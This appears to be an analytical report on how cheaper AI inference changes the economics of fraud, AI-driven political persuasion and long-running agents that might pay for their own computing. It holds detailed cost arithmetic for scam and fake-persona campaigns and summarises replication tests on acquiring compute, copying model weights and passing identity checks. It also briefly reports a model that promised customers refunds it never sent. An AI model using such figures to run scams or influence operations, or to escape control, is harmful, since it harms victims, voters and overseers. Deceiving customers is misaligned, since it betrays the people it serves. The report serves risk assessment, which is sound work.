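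If each of these emails had cost five cents, as in the 2024 study, a click would have cost about $1.12 before labour. At the 2.35% rate, each paying victim would cost $48, well below the $136 payoff. At 0.6%, the cost would be $186 and the campaign would lose money. A model ten times cheaper would cut the $186 to $52, so token prices can determine whether a campaign with a low success rate makes money. However, the emails to older people probably cost less than five cents each, because they didn't need individual web research.

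### Phone calls and short chats

Phone scams have been harder to scale up than email scams because a person has to make each call. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built a system that makes the calls itself. They asked 240 people to play an employee at a fictional company who knew confidential information. The system got that information from 52% of them. The rate was 77% among people who had no warning and 33% among those with the strongest warning.

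Each successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16, which implies that the average call cost a little under 40 cents. Synthesizing the voice accounted for 72% of the cost, so a free language model would have saved at most 28%. The participants were protecting made-up information and had nothing of their own to lose. If only one in a hundred real targets gave up their information, each success would cost about $38.

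*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) found far lower costs in a test of text chats. Ten models each played a seller who offers free furniture but asks for a delivery fee of $35 or $70 in advance. The same model also played the buyer. Buyers paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, and running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment. Eight of the ten models played the seller in nearly every conversation, while Grok always refused. The most suspicious type of buyer paid in only 21% of the conversations where the model agreed to play the seller.

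These buyers were models instructed to want the furniture, so the payment rate is weak evidence about real people. The cost of a conversation, about 1.5 cents, is more informative. A scammer collecting $35 from each victim would cover the token bill if one person in 2,300 paid. Ten minutes of labour at the Russian wage costs 91 cents, so a human scammer would need one person in 38 to pay.

### Romance scams and captive workers

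In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer spends weeks building an emotional bond and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact and built trust, mostly through text. All 34 insiders asked about AI said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate and polish messages and draft replies.

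Insiders said cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than model access. This is unusually direct evidence that the price of running AI held criminals back, though it only stopped them from replacing the workers they already had.

That barrier may since have disappeared. In a two-month chat with 50 messages a day, a model that rereads 5,000 tokens for each message would read 15 million tokens. At the off-peak V4 Flash price, that would cost $3.30 even without a cache discount, and the replies would add a few cents. If prices fell at Roodman and Bye's average rate, the same chat would have cost roughly thirteen times as much a year earlier, or about $44. If a captive worker costs the syndicate $300 a month and keeps 30 chats going, each chat costs $20 over two months. The $300 is a guess, but at any figure close to it, the model would have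 become cheaper than the worker within the past year.

The same researchers tested whether a model can build trust. For a week, 22 volunteers each chatted with two partners, without knowing that one was a model. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% (about ten people) and the human partners 18% (about four). The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. They also promoted a different app from the model's. The volunteers had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas many real targets drop out early.

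Scam workers currently drop people who have little money, reply slowly or keep expressing doubts, because building trust takes a lot of labour. With cheap models, scammers could afford to keep talking to these people, as Herley's condition predicts. But insiders said that senior staff always take over to extract the money. Unless that changes, the number of victims will depend on how many skilled people are available for this last step.

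### Have losses risen as prices fell?

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, is the first to have a separate section on AI. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, total reported losses rose 26% to $20.9 billion, and complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of that.

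According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI thinks the true figure for AI-assisted fraud could be higher. Victims have little way of knowing whether a model wrote the messages they received. Mai and colleagues (2026) add in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* that incident reports rarely record which model the criminals used.

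Losses were already rising fast before AI got cheaper, and they kept rising as it did. The FBI's total rose 49%, from $6.9 billion in 2021 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. If the cost of running models had been the main limit on fraud, a thirteenfold fall in that cost in a year should have raised losses by much more than 26%, unless criminals are slow to adopt new tools.

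Cryptocurrency explains more of the recent rise in losses than AI does. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) reports losses of $11.3 billion in complaints involving cryptocurrency, up from $9.2 billion. That increase is about half of the overall $4.3 billion rise. Some of these frauds also used AI, so the two explanations overlap.

The average loss per complaint rose by about 7%, to $20,700, and complaints that mentioned AI averaged about $40,000, so the figures don't show a shift towards victims with less money. AARP, an organization for older Americans, reports that losses among people aged 60 and over rose by about 60% to $7.7 billion, and this rise made up roughly two-thirds of the total increase. Older people often have enough savings to make scamming them worthwhile, whatever AI tokens cost.

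HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* lists phishing among the most common complaints, yet it isn't on IC3's list of the ten costliest crimes. Victims who lose money after a phishing email may report the theft under another heading. But a click often leads to no loss, so click rates in trials are a poor guide to harm.

Complaints are also an unreliable measure of fraud. The US Federal Trade Commission put reported losses at $10 billion for 2023, up $1 billion, according to *Can LLMs be Scammed?* (2024). *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) cites a later figure of $12.5 billion, up 25%. But *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* cites the agency's estimate that actual losses in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion, because most victims never report. A small change in how many victims complain could therefore produce rises of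 this size. British figures also depend on what they include. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) cites a cost to the economy of £14.7 billion a year from online scams and fraud, including nearly £1.3 billion that individuals lost to payment fraud.

### Payment as the tighter limit

A fraudster who has persuaded a victim still has to receive the money and keep it. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) separates costs that fraudsters can spread over many transactions, such as software, from those that recur with each new cash-out account. Each account needs its own registration, bank card or money mule, so the cost per account doesn't fall as the fraud grows. A platform that detects the scheme can freeze the money before the fraudster withdraws it.

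In the earlier example, 50 people who received the plausible email were willing to pay $2,000 each. If banks close the scammer's accounts after ten payments, the plausible email brings in $20,000, the same as the far-fetched one, and costs slightly more in tokens. Cheap AI conversations then help only by letting the scammer choose the ten richest victims.

The limit is even tighter for small frauds. Gressel and colleagues report that scam compounds pay $70 to $100 for identities to use in setting up social media profiles. If the furniture scam needed a $70 account and each victim paid $35, the scammer would need three payments through that account to make a profit. The tokens cost a few cents, so making them free wouldn't change that. Squire's test didn't include getting an account, keeping a listing online or moving the money.

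Banks and police can also step in after the victim has agreed to pay. One of the older people who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction. HSToday reports that an FBI operation warned roughly 8,000 victims of investment fraud and prevented more than $500 million in further losses.

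Fraudsters respond by moving to payment methods with weaker checks. Losses through cryptocurrency kiosks, machines that turn cash into cryptocurrency, rose 58% in 2025 to $389 million. Banks cannot reverse these payments, so the fraudster may not need a mule. Models may also help fraudsters recruit more mules, because recruiting them mostly involves conversation.

The case for expecting more victims of small scams therefore depends on payment systems as much as on models. A human scammer had little reason to spend an hour on someone who could lose only $35, which protected many people. They lose that protection when a scammer has a model that will do the work and an account that can receive the money. Official statistics would be slow to show the change, since few people report the loss of a delivery fee to the FBI. Payment companies and marketplaces would see it sooner, as a growing number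 of small payments to new accounts, and they can also close those accounts.

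## Political persuasion at scale

Unlike a fraudster, who collects money from each victim, someone who wants to swing an election collects nothing from the people they persuade. They have to pay to make a message, get a person to read or answer it, and change that person's mind for long enough to matter. Cheaper inference cuts the cost of making the message but does much less to cut the cost of the other two steps.

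### Making the message

Micah Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) came out the year after ChatGPT's release, when many people worried that models would write propaganda more cheaply than paid staff. The savings depend mainly on how much human checking the models' drafts need.

Suppose a propagandist pays a writer $20 an hour to produce ten short posts an hour, or $2 a post. Checking a model's draft at the same wage takes a minute and costs 33 cents. If half the drafts are usable, each usable post costs 67 cents in labour. If only one in six is usable, each costs $2 and the model saves nothing. The output tokens for a 100-word post cost about half a cent from Fable 5.2 and less than a hundredth of a cent from V4 Flash. Cheaper tokens would therefore save almost nothing, while a model reliable enough to post unchecked would save the 67 cents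 in labour.

### How far a conversation moves opinion

The largest experiments test persuasion through conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for nine minutes on average with a model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. In the average set-up, people ended up an average of 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group did, which doesn't mean that 9.4% of people switched sides. Talking with GPT-4.5 moved opinion 52% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

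Not every study finds that conversation helps. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments around three elections. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that this was roughly four times the effect of political advertising. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025).

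Effects on voting intentions were smaller in the United States. The share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris model, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump model. Participants knew the model would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is uncertain (Nature Asia, 2025).

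Newer models persuade better. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found Claude 3.5 and 3.7 about as persuasive as campaign videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with models available in August 2025. A conversation with a model raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video.

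*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled human persuaders. The models moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The advantage came from speed, since the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them when the researchers held the models to the length and pace of human messages.

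*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that models could raise petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but found no correlation between a model's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. Surveys of opinion may therefore overstate or understate how many votes a model would win.

### Do cheap models persuade as well?

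Larger models seem to be only moderately more persuasive. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, ten times as much training compute increased persuasion by about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size but had different later training differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At each turn, the small model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

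A propagandist couldn't copy this with a laptop alone, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations with real people. Chen and colleagues paid $2.39 for each conversation with a recruited participant, and at that rate 56,283 conversations would cost about $135,000. But a propagandist would need to collect them only once, and writing 12 replies instead of one costs very little because the model writing them is so small.

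Models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with checkable claims. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that fact-checking rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the later study of experts, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion.

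Other studies give mixed evidence on whether using facts makes a model more persuasive. Lin and colleagues' models raised intentions to vote for the Canadian Conservative Pierre Poilievre by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when told to avoid facts. Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that telling models to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. They also warn that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse in other ways, in which case experiments like Lin's would exaggerate the importance of facts. The best instructions evidently differ between models, so a campaign would have to test them on its own model.

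### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the study of experts, among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

A campaign can avoid much of this loss by talking to people just before they vote. But it then has to reach them all in a short time, while other campaigns are also competing for their attention.

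### The cost of persuading one voter

In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues also measured the cost of recruiting people to talk to a political chatbot. They spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to chat, and 55 people wrote at least one message. A second campaign offered $1 for taking part and brought in 102 people for $264.35 in ads and gift cards. The third option was Prolific, a site that pays people to join studies. Inference cost about 5 cents per conversation.

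In their surveys, a conversation raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points straight away and about 5 points a month later. They therefore calculate

cost per persuaded voter = (recruitment + inference) / 0.05.

The table shows their results recalculated first with inference at a tenth of the price, and then at the original price with a model 50% more persuasive. That is roughly how much more persuasive than videos newer models were in 2026.

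| How the campaign finds listeners | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter | With inference at a tenth of the price | With a model 1.5 times as persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ad, no payment | $3.68 | $74 | $73 | $49 |
| Meta ad, $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 | $52 | $35 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $47 | $32 |

Inference makes up only 1% to 2% of the $74 cost of persuading one voter, so a tenfold cut in its price would save 90 cents per persuaded voter, and free inference would save $1. Switching to a model that cost a tenth as much to run but was 30% less persuasive would raise the total to about $104.

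The cost of persuading a voter depends far more on timing than on the token price. Based on the immediate effect of 13 points, it is $18 to $28 per voter. If the effect fades to about a seventh of its original size over ten months, as it did in the study of experts, the cost rises to roughly $130 to $200.

The study's arithmetic is right, but two of its choices make the chatbots look more cost-effective than they are. The $53 figure counts anyone who wrote even one message, whereas the median conversation in the surveys had at least four turns. Only 73 of the 102 people wrote a second message, and counting only them raises the cost to $73. The study also counts someone as a "persuaded voter" if they newly support one policy, though they may still vote as before.

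The comparison with advertising is weaker still. Chen and colleagues put the cost of persuading a voter with video ads at $100. They start from the same 5-point effect, assume that only 1% of it survives outside a survey, where people pay less attention, and divide the price of a view, 5 cents, by the result. That 1% was the lowest estimate among the 12 experts they consulted. The median was 14%, which gives a cost of about $7. They don't reduce the chatbots' effect in the same way, although they noticed that people who came through Meta seemed less willing to engage than those on Prolific.

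If a share *d* of the survey effect survives, video ads cost $1/*d* per persuaded voter. Chatbots are cheaper only when *d* is below about 1.4% to 2.1%, depending on how the campaign recruits. The study therefore doesn't establish that chatbots were cheaper in 2025. A model 1.5 times as persuasive would raise those thresholds to only about 2% to 3%.

Spending more also can't recruit an unlimited number of listeners. Prolific had around 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 persuaded voters. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw the paid Meta ad then wrote two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the ad to 130 million Americans would yield about 57,000 persuaded voters, or 4.4 for every 10,000 people reached.

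A campaign that needs 10,000 more votes to win a state would pay $740,000 at $74 per vote, which is little for a major campaign. But at 4.4 votes per 10,000 people reached, the ad would have to reach about 23 million people, and only a few states have that many.

### The 2026 midterms and covert operations

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this was more than 3,000 times the amount spent promoting such ads in the 2024 US election cycle. The $187 million paid for showing the ads, not making them. At the $50 per thousand views that practitioners quoted to Chen and colleagues, it would buy 3.7 billion views, or about 14 for every American adult.

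*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI by mid-October. If the $137 million covers the same ads, advertisers spent an average of about $620,000 on showing each one. Even if AI saved $50,000 on producing each ad, that would be only 8% of this amount.

The jump in spending probably reflects campaigns using AI to make ads they would have bought airtime for anyway. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party were behind 90% of the ads. Both parties can buy the same tools at the same prices, so cost can't explain that gap. It more likely reflects a difference in how willing they were to use AI, or to be seen using it.

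In late October, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the effect on voters was yet to be seen. It will be hard to measure because AI ads ran alongside conventional ones. Many viewers could not have known which was which, because more than 70% of the AI videos carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

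Evidence about covert operations is thinner. In the study of experts, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports, including one that Anthropic published in September 2026, of campaigns and covert operations that use models to chat by text with ordinary people, including voters. Operators have evidently adopted the method, but that doesn't show whether it works on people who never agreed to take part.

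### The case that attention is the limit

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused too much on how persuasive messages are and too little on how many people see them. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. A widely seen message of average persuasiveness therefore usually has more effect than a highly persuasive one with a typical audience.

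The experiments show how expensive attention is. In the study of experts, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, for which participants earned about £2.80, at £12 an hour. A model writing six replies of about 300 words each would cost roughly 15 cents on Fable 5.2 and a third of a cent on V4 Flash. Models in that study also raised donations to Save the Children by about 21p per person compared with a neutral chat, which is about a tenth of what the researchers paid each person for ten minutes.

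Distrust of AI looks like a weaker limit. Chen and colleagues had one chatbot introduce itself as an AI and another pose as a human, and the two were equally persuasive. But those participants had agreed to talk. People who distrust AI may ignore an unexpected message from a political chatbot, so distrust could still limit persuasion by making attention harder to get.

### The case that cheap personas get round it

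Those who worry about swarms of AI personas reply that an operator doesn't have to pay for attention one conversation at a time. A persona, which is an invented person with an account and a history, can join a local or hobby group, where the real members give it their attention for free. It can chat for months about ordinary things and bring up politics only now and then. Other personas can agree with it, which makes a fringe opinion look common.

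Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations keep a chatbot's persuasive effect from fading or make it stronger. Chen and colleagues expect people to grow more open to persuasion by a chatbot they have come to trust, but concede that flooding social media may prove more cost-effective than the chatbots they tested.

The price of inference could matter a great deal here, because an AI persona has to read and write every day. One that reads 100,000 tokens and posts 50 replies of 50 words each day would cost about $340 a year on Fable 5.2 at full input prices and about $9 on V4 Flash. Ten thousand personas would cost $3.4 million a year on Fable 5.2 or $88,000 on V4 Flash. A government could afford either sum, but a small activist group could raise only the second.

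The accounts may cost more than the tokens. If platforms close each account after three months, a persona needs four accounts a year. Some scam compounds pay $70 for an identity, and at that price four accounts cost $280. Tokens add $9, so a tenfold fall in the token price would cut the $289 total by only 3%. Each time a platform closes an account, the persona also loses any trust it had built up.

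A persona that costs $289 a year would have to persuade about six people a year to match the $48 per person persuaded that Chen and colleagues calculated for Prolific. None of these experiments followed people who had spent months in a group with a persona, so it is unclear whether one could do this, though six people a year seems achievable for an account that talks to people every day. Platforms can make it harder by finding fake accounts sooner. If each account lasted only a month, the persona would cost about $850 a year and would have to persuade about 18 people, with much less time to win their trust.

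The companies that run popular chatbots already have an audience, because hundreds of millions of people talk to these systems every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could tilt a political contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for. An outsider who gained control of such a system could do the same. Neither would have to pay to reach people, and users' subscriptions might cover the cost of running the model.

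## Agents that work for days or pay for their own computing

An agent that spends days on a single job uses many more tokens than a fake social media persona, which reads and writes a little each day. The agent may also fail at the end, whereas a bad post costs the persona's operator almost nothing. If the agent used as many tokens every half hour as the $3.20 attempt in the first pricing example, three days of work would cost about $460 on Fable 5.2 and $10 on V4 Flash. Whether that is cheap depends on how often such jobs succeed and what a person would charge to do them.

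### How long a task an agent can finish

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, expresses their abilities as time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent is expected to complete in half its attempts. METR runs an agent six times on each of its tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The agent usually finishes several times faster than the human.

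In early 2026 the longest measured time horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warns against taking the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version that METR (2026) released in January take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. Since May, METR has labelled all figures above 16 hours unreliable. In June, METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5, but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

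The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their actual length. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times, which changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

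METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, extrapolated from benchmark scores for September 2026, with figures from inside AI companies. The extrapolated horizon is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam discusses the objection that some of the jobs employees give to models may be impossible. Even so, someone who leaves an agent alone for days should expect less from it than the METR figures suggest.

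### Ord's case that an hour of agent work is getting dearer

An agent that can complete longer tasks is of little use to a buyer if it costs more than a person would charge for the same work. Ord raised this possibility in December 2025 in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, comparing the best agents to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but not what is practical.

Ord used a METR chart that plots each model's 50% horizon against the most it may spend on a task. Dividing the spending by the horizon gives the cost per hour of work, measured by the time a human would need. Ord calls the point where this hourly cost is lowest the model's sweet spot. Beyond it, each extra dollar adds less to the horizon, until the curve is nearly flat.

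The sweet spots ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. The models cost much more near the top of their curves, where Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3, at its full horizon of an hour and a half, cost $350. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, which Ord took as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that practical use would fall further behind METR's trend.

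Ord acknowledges that the chart covers few models and that the analysis doesn't plot hourly cost against release date. Ord also notes that most of the high figures come from o3 and GPT-5, whose costs METR estimated from the prices of o1, an older, expensive model.

### The case that agents cost about 3% of human pay

In 2026, a critic of Ord's argument analyzed METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, the critic took the successful runs on tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as its 50% horizon and divided the cost of the tokens by what a human would earn for the same task. The median ratio for recent frontier models was roughly 3%. The ratio did not trend upward as horizons grew from minutes to hours, and among successful runs it was no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones.

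The critic also estimated each model's affordable horizon, the longest task it has at least a 50% chance of completing within a spending cap. That chance is the probability that the model completes a task of that length, multiplied by the probability that a successful run stays under the cap. The affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at 1/32 of human pay, although the tightest caps ruled some models out.

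The two methods disagree because Ord's numerator is the spending limit per task, while the critic's is the amount actually spent. GPT-5 succeeded on tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but on METR's chart it needs a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. METR fits its curve to tasks of all lengths, so successes on four-hour tasks help raise the 50% point to 1.6 hours, and the limit has to be high enough to pay for those longer runs. Ord in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours. The critic calculates that this overstates the typical hourly cost of a success by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

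Ord's figures show how much a buyer must be willing to risk on each task to get the horizon that METR reports, but the critic is right that they don't show what an ordinary task costs. An error that varies so much between models could also create a trend where none exists.

### What the 3% leaves out

The 3% figure covers only the cost of successful runs. Models tend to succeed on tasks that are cheap for their length, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of a randomly chosen task. It is also a median, which can be far below the average cost per run that a buyer pays. If nine runs cost $1 each and a tenth costs $100, the median is $1 but the average is $10.90.

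Failed attempts add to the cost. If half of all attempts fail and failures cost as much as successes, the ratio per success is 6%. If each failed run instead uses ten times as many tokens as a successful one, the ratio is 33%. The critic found that counting failures raised the median for some reasoning models, including o1 and o3, but produced no upward trend.

Retrying doesn't always help. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a buyer has 99 two-hour tasks that split this way and would each cost $240 in human pay. The buyer tries each task up to four times, at $7.20 a try, and stops on success. If each try at a mixed task has a 50% chance of success, the buyer pays for about 227 tries and gets about 64 finished tasks, at about $26 each. That is 11% of the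 human pay, compared with 3% for a single try, and 35 tasks remain undone.

The buyer also has to know which attempts worked. If a person paid the same $120 an hour spends 20 minutes checking each attempt, the cost per finished task rises to about $168, or 70% of what a person would be paid to do it. An attacker often avoids this expense because, for example, trying a stolen password shows whether it works.

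The capped horizon is much better evidence than the 3%, because it limits the cost of failure. Suppose a buyer stops every attempt when its cost reaches 1/32 of human pay (about 3.1%). At the capped 50% horizon, half the attempts succeed, so each success costs at most 6.25% of human pay on average, not counting any checking. For tasks of a few hours, the critic therefore has the stronger argument. The estimates of human time remain a weak point. If METR has overestimated them by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considers possible, a 3% ratio is really 7%, which is still cheap.

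### Tasks that take a person days

None of this evidence reaches far beyond a day of human work. For longer tasks, a useful starting point is a model that Ord proposed earlier in 2025, in which an agent runs the same risk of failure in every hour of the task. If its 50% horizon is *T*, it completes a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*T*). If each attempt costs a share *r* of human pay, the cost ratio per success is

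*r* × 2^(*t*/*T*).

The table takes *r* as 3% and *T* as 12 hours, then changes one of them at a time.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success | Cost ratio per success | With tokens at a tenth of the price | With a 24-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 50% | 6% | 0.6% | 4% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 12% | 1.2% | 6% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 48% | 5% | 12% |
| 60 hours | 3% | 96% | 10% | 17% |
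| 96 hours | 0.4% | 768% | 77% | 48% |

Cutting prices tenfold saves more than doubling a model's time horizon on tasks that take a person up to about 80 hours, and less on longer tasks. If prices fall thirteenfold and horizons double three times over a year, better models save more than lower prices on tasks longer than about 51 hours. Capability therefore limits very long work more than price does, because the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the task, while lower prices reduce the cost of each attempt only by a fixed factor.

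The model probably overstates the cost of some long jobs. Costs rise more slowly with the length of the job if an agent is less likely to fail once it has made a good start. Dividing the job reduces costs far more. An agent that can check and save its work every 12 hours could do the 60-hour task as five separate pieces. Each piece would cost 6% of what a human would be paid to do it, so the whole task would also cost 6% of human pay instead of 96%.

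A lot of crime consists of short, separate tasks, such as searching contracts for flaws or trying one online shop after another. METR would count a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Running a business for months can't be divided this way, because a bad decision in the first week can ruin the rest of the work.

### An agent with rent to pay

An agent that had to pay for its own computing, whether it worked for a criminal or for nobody, would need income every month. A computer rented at $3 an hour costs $72 a day, or $2,160 for a 30-day month. The cost depends heavily on how the agent gets its computing. The token prices below are based on the same use per half hour as in the three-day example.

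| Source of computing | Cost per month | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from V4 Flash, off-peak | about $100 | DeepSeek |
| Tokens from Fable 5.2 | about $4,600 | Anthropic |
| One rented machine at $3 an hour | $2,160 | the rental company |
| Eight such machines, for a large open-weight model | $17,280 | the rental company |
| A $2,000 graphics card and a small open-weight model | about $100 | whoever houses it |

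Most of the $2,160 buys independence from the companies that sell tokens. An agent that didn't need to hide could run for about $100.

An agent that rents its computing for $2,160 a month would need 108 hours of paid work at $20 an hour to cover the rent, or 18 hours at $120. An agent that works several times faster than a person could do this within a month, if people hired it. It could also cover the rent through theft, for example by selling access to 11 hacked online shops a month at $200 each. The 2025 scan of 2,849 smart contracts made $218 after model costs, about a tenth of the monthly rent.

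If inference becomes ten times cheaper, other people's agents can do the same honest work for less, and customers will pay less for it. An agent selling ordinary coding might then see its income fall about as fast as its computing bill. The proceeds of theft and fraud don't depend on what computing costs, so cheaper inference probably makes crime more profitable relative to honest work.

### Customers, identity and payment

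To be paid, an agent needs an account in somebody's name. Freelance marketplaces and banks ask for identity documents, and many cloud companies want a payment card. A criminal can supply these, and the agent is then a tool in a business with a human owner. An agent with no owner has to buy or forge an identity, persuade a person to lend one, or deal only with sellers who accept cryptocurrency and don't check identity. The $70 to $100 that scam compounds pay for an identity is a small part of a $2,160 bill but most or all of a $100 one.

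RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, covers the steps an agent would need to replicate itself: getting money and computing, stealing a model's parameters, installing a copy elsewhere and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, or on 9 counting only the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud machines and copy parameters out of poorly protected systems, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that none of them posed a credible threat of replicating on its own. Those models are now well over a year old, but better coding ability may not be enough to get an agent past identity checks.

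### Have agents earned a living?

Agents have had mixed results in business trials. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, while people stocked the shelves. The shop lost money in its first month, partly because the model sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. With newer models and better tools, the shop later made a profit in most weeks.

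Claude Opus 4.6 did better in a February 2026 simulation by the company Andon Labs. It started with $500 and a virtual vending machine, and after a simulated year it had about $8,000 on average. That profit of about $625 a month would pay for six agents on V4 Flash but cover less than a third of the rent on the $3 machine. The model made the profit partly by promising customers refunds that it never sent, which real customers would have reported to their banks.

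Freelance work is a harder test, because the customer decides whether the job is done. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gave agents 240 projects that freelancers had completed for about $630 on average. In October 2025 the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of them. At that rate an agent earns at most about $16 per project attempted, if its successes are worth as much as the average, and would have to attempt 137 projects a month to pay $2,160. Bad reviews would drive its customers away long before then. A newer agent that succeeded on a quarter of the projects would need to attempt only 14 a month.

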